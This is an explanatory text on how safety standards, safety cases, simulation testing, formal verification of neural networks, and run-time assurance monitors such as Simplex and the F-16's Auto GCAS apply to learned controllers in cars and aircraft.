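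ISO 26262 calls for more rigorous work at higher Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. At ASIL A, it strongly recommends tests that run every statement in the code. At ASIL D, it strongly recommends tests that show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. More rigorous work should leave fewer faults, but nobody can convert "ASIL D" into a number of software failures per hour.

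Over-reliance affects the score for avoiding harm. A hazard gets the mildest score if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, the middle score if at least 90% could, and the worst score below that. The standard assumes that these drivers are fit to drive and obey the law. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, at most 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle, far below 99%, though real roads may differ. If engineers assumed 99% for a hazard that otherwise had the worst scores, they would develop the function to ASIL B instead of D.

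### Where learned components don't fit

In conventional assurance, engineers break a requirement for the aircraft down into requirements for its software, and programmers turn those into code. An assessor can then trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the aviation standard for machine learning, explains that this tracing fails for learned systems because the machine produces the detailed design itself, and nobody can trace that design directly to the system's purpose. Engineers therefore cannot link "recognise a runway in rain" to particular weights, or remove the weights that serve no requirement.

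Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, is also much less informative for a neural network. The code that runs the network consists largely of loops that multiply numbers by weights and add up the results, so processing a single photograph runs nearly all of it. A tester could replace every trained weight with a random number and get the same coverage, although the network would no longer recognise anything. Coverage can still help testers find mistakes in the loops.

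In its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK aviation regulator, the CAA, similarly judges that existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not deal adequately with machine learning.

### What standards bodies have added

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles where nothing has broken. Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, so a search for faults would have found nothing. Under the standard, the maker should look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that turn them into a hazard, such as a stopped car beyond a bend at night. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker should test to uncover unknown hazardous situations, then make the known ones safer by redesigning the system or limiting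 its use.

The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops supervising. Its weak point is unknown hazardous situations, which nobody can count. The maker has to argue that few remain, but road tests can give that argument only limited support because of the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers topics the older standards barely address, such as how to specify, collect and maintain a data set. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among countries than a full standard. ISO (2026) lists proposals from February for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements, so a larger revision may follow.

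For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and as a tool for developing safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for the first, engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods for the second, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. Many deep networks would probably fall into the second or third class, depending on how much they have to do.

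TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for makers to meet. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, still showed Part 1, which covers the requirements, as a project in May 2026. Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

The aviation standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324, is also unfinished. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

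Its first issue will cover only networks that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze before use, and only up to development level C. A learned component therefore could not perform a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, unless something else in the design reduced the effect of that failure. The road vehicle standards have no similar limit. But the aviation limit depends on a correct hazard rating. Boeing mistakenly rated the failure of MCAS as "major", which corresponds to level C, so a learned component could have done the job of MCAS under that rating.

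### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

The most detailed public guidance is EASA's concept paper of March 2024, which for now excludes the two strictest development levels. It proposes "learning assurance", which replaces the chain from requirement to code with evidence about the data, the training and the trained network. For example, an applicant seeking approval for a network that finds the runway in a camera image would provide this evidence for that network.

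**Operating conditions.** The applicant lists the conditions in which the network must work, such as distance, approach angle, light and rain, including those that matter only to the camera, such as contrast or blur from vibration. If the network's limits are narrower than the aircraft's, the system needs to detect when it is outside them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls this list crucial to the developer's argument because it also determines which data to collect.

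**Data requirements.** The applicant then specifies how accurate the images and their labels must be, where they may come from, and how completely they must cover the operating conditions. One way to check coverage is to divide each condition into ranges and count the images in every combination. Ten conditions with five ranges each give about 9.8 million combinations, so most will contain no images. EASA accepts that experts will have to judge completeness case by case.

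The applicant divides the images into one set for training, one for comparing versions during development and one for the final test. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data point with the other two. If the images come from video, the test set can meet this rule and still contain near-copies of images in the other sets, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart count as different data points. A careful applicant would therefore put all the images from any one flight in the same set.

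**Training.** The applicant records how it trained the network and shows that it can repeat the process. The network may not go on learning in service. EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new images than on its training images. Statistical learning theory supplies one:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here *n* is the number of training images, *d* measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit, and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. If *n* and *d* are both one million, the limit is 0.83, so a network with 1% errors in training could have up to 84% errors in use. Lowering the limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often useless for large networks and allows applicants to derive one from the test set instead. By a standard formula, about 15,000 test images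 are enough for a gap of one percentage point at 95% confidence, however large the network is. But the test images have to be a random sample of the images the camera will capture in service, and one percentage point is still a wide margin for software that processes several images a second.

To verify the trained network, the applicant runs the test set and checks for stability and robustness. Stability means that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not change the output much. Robustness means that the network can handle adverse conditions, such as fog, and inputs from outside its operating conditions. An applicant that retrains the network after poor results may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

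EASA also wants confirmation that the tests covered every pair of operating conditions. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 1,125 pairings, and fewer than a hundred well-chosen images could include them all. However, tests could cover each pair of high speed, darkness and manoeuvring traffic without combining all three, and Ford doubted its own emergency braking when all three occurred together.

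**Verification on the target hardware.** A network trained on large computers usually must be converted to run on a small one in the aircraft, and the conversion may round its weights. The applicant repeats the tests on the actual processor, then with the sensors attached, and explains any differences. EASA notes that graphics processors, which many networks run on, still need their own guidance.

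EASA's paper also considers systems that could create over-reliance unacceptable in aviation. Its criterion is whether the user is able to oversee the system, which the applicant should confirm through tests. The applicant should also assess whether users will lose skills, and plan training to prevent this, much as Bainbridge recommended. These aims are sensible, but testing whether people *can* oversee a system does not show whether they will. By week four of the month-long Tesla trial, many drivers had found ways to avoid watching the road, although they were still able to watch it.

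Other researchers doubt the process as a whole. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that applicants can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. The requirement that a system pose "no risk" of over-reliance seems likely to be one that they cannot verify. EASA (2026) has since made the principle more workable by saying that assurance should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

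### A safety case for a pedestrian-detecting brake

A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim, divides that claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each.

AMLAS, a method the University of York published in 2021, helps engineers build the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, verification and deployment. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle. It was written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, but much of it is also useful for driver-assistance systems.

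Suppose a carmaker claims that its brake is acceptably safe on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h. To follow AMLAS, it must first turn "brakes in time" into a requirement for the network. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in the half-second that the system needs to confirm a pedestrian and build up brake pressure. On a dry road, decelerating at 8 m/s², the car needs another 12 metres to stop. The engineers add a margin to this 19-metre total and require the network to recognise pedestrians from 25 metres away.

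| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition at 25 m leaves room to stop | The calculation and tests on a dry track | On a wet road with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 26 m |
| The images represent the pedestrians the car will meet | Counts by age, clothing, light and position | Hardly any show a child stepping out between parked cars |
| The network misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at 25 m | No misses among 300 pedestrians in the test set | The engineers had retrained the network after an earlier run on the same set |
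| It performs equally well in the car | The same tests on the car's processor | Rounding the weights made it miss small figures that the tests rarely included |
| It rarely brakes without cause | 100,000 km of recorded city driving | The route had no life-size posters of people at bus stops |
| Drivers stay as careful as before | Comparison of glances with the brake on and off | The comparison lasted a week, and habits change over months |

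The first objection is simple arithmetic, and the maker can answer it by requiring recognition at 30 metres or by lowering the maximum speed the claim covers. The second and fifth require more data, and the third requires a new test set. The objection about habits is probably the hardest to answer because it takes months of observation. It may be less serious here than for partial automation, because an emergency brake does nothing on an ordinary trip and so gives the driver little reason to look away.

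Each sub-claim can also become false after the car goes on sale. UL 4600 therefore requires makers to attach measurements to their claims and keep checking them in service. If the case assumes that the car misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians and reports from the road suggest that it misses 3%, the claim has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. The maker needs those reports to find the failure, and Ford's experience with missing crash data suggests that it may not always receive them.

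### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases in 2011. She argued that a team that has to show its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and, because of confirmation bias, overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example is a conventional aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod's safety case was little more than a year old, and it missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had treated the work largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for decades was safe. A driver who trusts her car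 because it has never yet made a mistake reasons in much the same way.

Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly made and that independent challenge is part of the method. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. In Assurance 2.0, a more recent approach by Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers record objections like those in the right-hand column above as part of the case and must answer them. Independent challenge largely answers Leveson's criticism, since it gives somebody the job of proving the team wrong. A safety case also has an advantage over a checklist, because an assessor who reads "no misses among 300 pedestrians" next to the claim it supports can ask where the 300 came from.

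But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had signed it off without checking it properly. An organisation that commissions such reviews could test how thorough they are with a method borrowed from airport security. It would plant a few known flaws in a safety case, such as a reused test set or a braking distance that holds only on dry roads, and count how many the reviewer finds.

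## Can testing and mathematical proof show that a learned controller is safe?

Ordinary driving is a slow and dangerous way to find out whether an emergency brake works when a child steps out between parked cars. Manufacturers can simulate this situation many times. For some properties of a neural network, they can also use mathematical proof, which covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones. Both methods usually rely on a model of the car and its surroundings, so the results are only as accurate as the model.

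### Describing a situation in numbers

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a situation by its parameters. For a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, these could be the two vehicles' speeds, the gap between them, the time the manoeuvre takes and the grip of the road. Combining ten values for each of these five parameters gives 100,000 tests. If each test takes ten seconds on one processor, 1,000 processors can finish them all in about 17 minutes, so the maker can repeat them after every software update. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that simulation makes rare and hazardous situations reproducible.

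As with a data set, engineers can measure coverage by counting the combinations that the tests include, but tests with full coverage can still miss a failure. If the software fails only when the gap is between 12.0 and 12.3 metres, tests at 10 and 15 metres will not reveal it. Coverage also excludes any parameter that nobody listed. If low sun is not on the list, the tests can cover every listed combination without the camera ever facing a low sun.

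### Searching for failures

Most cut-ins are easy, so a simulator that picks them at random spends nearly all its time on tests that the software passes. A search program instead measures how close each run came to a collision and uses the result to choose a harder cut-in.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of two failure-finding methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle merged into the truck's lane while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. One method, adaptive stress testing, learns which disturbances push the system towards failure and favours the more likely ones. The other trains a generative model to produce disturbances that cause failures. Both methods found failures, while ordinary random sampling found none. The researchers then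 used a statistical technique to reduce the failures to a few typical patterns of sensor noise. Engineers can learn more about what to fix from these patterns than from a collection of separate crashes.

Such a search can find failures but cannot show that none remain. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the space where failures occur. The number of failures found also doesn't measure how often they would happen on the road, because the search deliberately targets them.

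### Estimating a rare failure rate with fewer runs

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than 5 metres, and the software fails in 10% of those and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 cut-ins. An engineer could estimate this rate by simulating cut-ins as they occur in traffic and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs, *N*. For a small failure rate *P*, the typical relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(NP), so she would need about 10 million runs to get it down to 10%.

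Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. If *p(x)* is the probability of situation *x* in traffic and *q(x)* is its probability in the simulation, each failure counts with the weight *p(x)/q(x)*:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs

Suppose the engineer makes half of her runs short-gap cut-ins. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 runs she would see about 1,000 short gaps and 100 failures, and her estimate would be 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, which is 1 in 100,000. The typical error is again about 10%, but she needs 5,000 times fewer runs.

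### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

The weights are based on the assumption that one in 10,000 cut-ins has a short gap, and the 10% comes from the simulated sensors. An error in either causes an error in the result.

| What happens in reality | True failures per 100,000 cut-ins | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 1 | 1 |
| Short gaps are three times as common | 3 | 1 |
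| With real sensors, the software fails in 30% of short gaps | 3 | 1 |
| Both of these | 9 | 1 |
| The software also fails in 1 of every 20,000 ordinary cut-ins | 6 | Probably 1 |

In the three middle rows, a million more runs would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong number. She would need better traffic records or a better model of the sensors to correct it.

The last row shows a different weakness. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the method depends on the simulation being able to produce every kind of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) likewise warns that the method can fail when the sampling covers the relevant situations poorly. The engineer did simulate 1,000 ordinary cut-ins, but there is a 95% chance that none of them failed. In that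 case, her estimate would be six times too low, although the usual calculation would still put its error at about 10%. If one ordinary cut-in did fail, its weight of about 2 would push her estimate to roughly 1 in 1,000, about 17 times too high.

### Comparing the simulator with a real vehicle

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. Because of it, a simulated car can crash where a real one would not, which wastes engineers' time. Far worse, a simulated car can pass a test that the real one would fail.

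*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four ways of testing two driving systems on a small-scale vehicle with a real camera and lidar: pure simulation, a physical vehicle in a simulated world, mixed reality that combines real and virtual surroundings, and real driving. One system was built from separate modules, and the other used a single network from end to end. The study compared how the vehicle moved, what its sensors registered and how it behaved as a result. Pure simulation and tests of a physical vehicle in a simulated world both simplified important aspects of real motion and sensing. Mixed reality made perception more realistic without making the tests less safe or harder to control.

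The experiment took place indoors, so it provides little evidence about rain, glare or motorway speeds. It does suggest that makers should not assume a test is realistic just because it uses a physical car, since the images the controller receives may matter more.

A maker can check its simulator by repeating some of the tests on a track. But even if 60 track tests all agree with the simulator, by the rule of three the two could still disagree in up to 5% of cases. The agreement is reassuring about common behaviour, but it is almost useless for confirming a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

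### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a property, such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below this limit". A program called a solver then proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 if it is not. A network with two such neurons could be

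y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), for x between 0 and 1

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the range of possible values through the network. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 0.5. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which is true but too loose to prove the property. The sum can't actually reach 1, because both neurons would have to return 0.5, which would require *x* to be 0 and 1 at the same time.

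The solver can tighten the bound by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5. In the lower half, the first neuron always returns 0 and the second at most 0.5. In the upper half, it is the other way round. So *y* is at most 0.5 in both halves, and the property holds. If the limit had been 0.4, the solver could have returned *x* = 0 as a counterexample, because *y* is 0.5 there.

Splitting becomes expensive quickly. Each neuron that may be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce about 2 × 10^90 of them. Modern solvers avoid most of this work by using sloping lines as bounds in place of fixed numbers. For any *z* between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25. For the two neurons in the example, this gives

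y ≤ 0.5x + (0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.5

The *x* cancels out, so the solver proves the tighter bound without splitting any cases. In larger networks the lines are rarely this exact, so the solver splits the cases where they are still too loose.

### ACAS Xu and the first solvers

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the very large lookup table in an early version. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

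In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that splits a neuron into separate cases only when it can't otherwise settle whether a property holds, and used it on these networks. One property was that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three solvers each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

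Testing could have found many of those 47, since even the competition's deliberately simple entry found 38. But testing could not have produced the 139 proofs, because each one covers infinitely many encounters.

### What solvers could prove in 2026

The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems, on networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set of sentence-classification tasks with tiny networks. Excluding that set, α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

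Many of the problems concern robustness. The solver takes an image, allows every pixel to change by up to a small amount, and tries to prove that the network's answer stays correct. The winner's results varied a good deal between sets:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
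| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects after a tiny camera movement | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, with small transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, with the VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

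Network size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. No problem went unsolved for the largest network, although some of its properties let only a single pixel change. The solvers failed on more than a third of the problems for the transformers, which were about 2,000 times smaller. The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for carmakers, because no solver proved any of the 45 properties.

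Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One competition network, trained to classify small photographs into ten classes, got 84% of its test images right and was provably robust on 66% to pixel changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, got 57% right and was provably robust on 35%. An accuracy of 57% would be too low for an automatic brake that has to recognise pedestrians, even if the network were proved robust.

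### Can anyone trust the solver?

A claimed proof is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that one input. The organisers penalised at least one answer from eight of the 13 competing solvers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including one answer from the winner.

The transformer problems show how a false proof could go unnoticed. A solver called ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed to have proved all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT got full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The designers of this set had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose an unsound solver as a result. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other sets. ACT's 200 proofs may be genuine, but its score on this set is weak evidence that they are.

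Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. It solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, but the competition could detect a false proof only if another solver found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal that would be a better safeguard, making solvers output a proof that a separate program can check. A regulator should ask for a proof in this form before accepting it as evidence.

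Rounding is another source of error, because many solvers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the processor that runs it rounds its results. The competition's organisers acknowledge that an input very close to a limit may count as a counterexample on one machine but not on another. A maker can allow for this by proving that the network meets a stricter limit than it needs to.

### What a proof leaves open

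Even a correct proof covers only the stated property. For ACAS Xu, proving the property about an aircraft straight ahead rules out one bad piece of advice at one moment, but it doesn't show that a series of permitted turns keeps the aircraft apart.

The proofs may also cover a far narrower range of inputs than a controller would meet in the real world. In the camera-movement set, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. The 93 proofs are a technical achievement, but they fall far short of a proof about a camera on a moving car.

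Images raise a harder problem, because engineers have no complete description of what a pedestrian looks like. They can specify all the versions of a photograph in which each pixel is up to 8 levels brighter or darker, but rain, a different coat or a pushchair changes many pixels by much more. A range wide enough to include those changes would also include images that show nothing recognizable.

Some researchers work around this problem by training a generative network that turns a few numbers into an image. One set of competition problems uses such a network to produce road scenes with a vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The solver then tries to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every image that a range of inputs can produce. The winning solver proved this for 8 of the 21 problems,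 found counterexamples for 12 and left one unsettled. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar method and still calls scalable verification of such controllers an open challenge.

A safety proof based on generated images applies to real ones only if the generator can produce everything the camera will see. If the generator learned from photographs without pushchairs, the proof probably doesn't cover them, much as a sparse test set wouldn't. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) offers a partly statistical guarantee instead. Its controllers did better on safety than earlier ones in simulated aircraft landings and in lane-following with simulated and physical vehicles. For camera-based controllers, such a guarantee seems a more realistic aim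 than a complete proof.

### Proving the whole loop

A controller's output changes what its sensors measure next, so safety depends on the network and the vehicle together. To verify this closed loop, a solver starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of speeds and gaps. It works out every command the network could give, then every state the vehicle could reach by the next control step, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle stays safe from any of those starting states for the time covered.

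*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running four solvers on 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the speed of a car following another. Both cars are travelling at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the front car starts to brake at 2 m/s². All four solvers proved, in about three seconds or less, that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total at the starting speed.

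Manufacturers would want to make this kind of claim, but the proof covers only five seconds of a mild scenario. A hard stop on a dry road is about four times as sharp as the braking in the scenario. The proof also assumes that perception works, because the network receives exact distances and speeds.

A collision-avoidance problem shows how much can depend on the pilot. Nine small networks advise a pilot once a second to climb, descend or carry on. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another aircraft and is descending. The pilot must stay at least 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds.

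| Initial descent | Pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot always responds with the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the property holds depends entirely on how the pilot responds to the same advice. Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on a similar assumption about pilots, and engineers who use such a proof should test the assumption separately. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally when the ten seconds end, so a violation is not a collision. The property is stricter than safety requires in that respect, but too weak in another, because it covers nothing after ten seconds. Bak and Tran analysed ACAS Xu itself in closed loop and reported the result in a 2022 paper, *Neural network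 compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe*.

A proof's result also depends on the model of the vehicle. In a pendulum-balancing problem, three solvers proved that the controller works. The fourth treated the controller as acting continuously, although it actually acts 20 times a second, and found a violation.

Most of these proofs cover only seconds because the solver has to round each set of states outwards to be sure of including every possible state. If this made the set 5% wider at every step, with ten steps a second, it would be about 11 times too wide after five seconds and 17,000 times too wide after 20. In a spacecraft-docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated sets grew so much that no solver could prove the property for the full range of starting states. The networks had at most about 1,000 neurons, and the controllers took no more than 12 inputs.

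Engineers can avoid the time limit by proving that every safe state leads to another safe state, so the system stays safe for as long as the model holds. Ladner and colleagues include 12 problems of this kind, on control tasks with two to six state variables. The winner proved six of them and refuted the other six. Few real vehicles are that simple, but a controller for a single axis of a factory machine might be.

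### Which claims each method can support

| Method | Claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | The software passed these situations | The list of parameters and the simulator |
| Search for failures | This failure exists | Whether it also happens in a real vehicle |
| Importance sampling | The failure rate is about this high | The traffic data, the sensor model and the choice of samples |
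| Track comparison | The simulator agrees with reality this often | How well the track tests represent the rest |
| Network verification | No input in this range breaks this property | The property, the range and a correct solver |
| Closed-loop verification | The system stays within these limits for this long | All of that, and the model of the vehicle and operator |

The maker of an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians from 25 metres could combine several of these methods. It could prove that the control software always commands full braking when the network detects a pedestrian within that distance, run track tests to check that the car then stops in time, and use importance sampling to estimate how often the whole system fails in simulated traffic. But no current method can prove that the network will detect every pedestrian. The maker can only estimate how often it will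 miss one, using real or simulated pedestrians that may not represent those the car will encounter.

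## Can a simpler system keep a learned controller within safe limits?

In run-time assurance, a simpler, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the system is about to cross a safety limit. Engineers can use it to help prevent a collision even if they can't prove that a neural network will detect every pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this as a practical complement to testing and verification, because neither can cover every situation a vehicle will meet in use.

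### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the basic design of the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with four parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, operates the vehicle nearly all the time. A backup controller continuously computes a simple safe response, such as full braking. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the complex controller's commands, and a switch hands control to the backup when the vehicle nears a safety limit. Ancel (2022), writing about small drones, adds that the monitor should be independent of the system it checks, less complex and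 less likely to fail.

Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, and they don't have to repeat the work each time they retrain the network. The saving can be very large, because an accident now requires two failures:

accidents per hour = times the backup is needed per hour × chance that it fails when needed

Suppose a manufacturer wants at most one collision per 100 million hours, and its backup fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The network can then rely on the backup at most once per 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without an intervention would support the claim that the network meets this limit, and 100 test cars could drive those hours in under two weeks. Without a backup, the same cars would have to drive for about 340 years without a collision to support the manufacturer's target.

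This calculation may be far too optimistic if it uses the backup's failure rate on ordinary roads, because the backup has to work in exactly the situations that defeated the network. The network also still has to be fairly good. Hobbs and colleagues stress that run-time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### When the backup has to take over

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time. A monitor that waited for a limit to be broken would act too late. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still reach a safe state.

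For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s (about 67 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

The backup must act before the obstacle is closer than 90 metres. It must act slightly sooner than that because the monitor checks only at intervals. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 3 metres between checks. With the obstacle 92 metres away, the car could still brake in time, but by the next check the distance would be 89 metres, so the monitor must switch to the backup at 92 metres.

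The 6 m/s² figure assumes a dry road. If a wet surface allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 127.5 metres to stop, and if the backup took over at 90 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h. Designers could always assume a wet road, but then the car would brake 37.5 metres earlier than necessary whenever the road was dry.

Engineers can calculate the set of safe states in advance, or the vehicle can repeatedly simulate its backup manoeuvre as it moves. Advance calculation is hard for complicated vehicles and often yields a set much smaller than the true one, so the backup intervenes unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce these interventions in mobile robots by adapting the set to the context and choosing among several backups. Their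 design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a controller that had learned by imitation. Simulating as the vehicle moves avoids the advance calculation, but long forecasts are sensitive to noise.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has had a run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since late 2014. It uses conventional software, and the "complex controller" it overrides is a human pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It does this by predicting the path of its own recovery manoeuvre. When that path, plus a safety margin, would touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

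In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and neither page lists crashes it failed to prevent. But an aircraft in a steep dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without it.

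Warnings alone had achieved much less. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 already had six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often sounded too early, which annoyed other pilots into ignoring them or switching them off.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore put preventing collisions last among its three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system does not interfere if it acts later than that.

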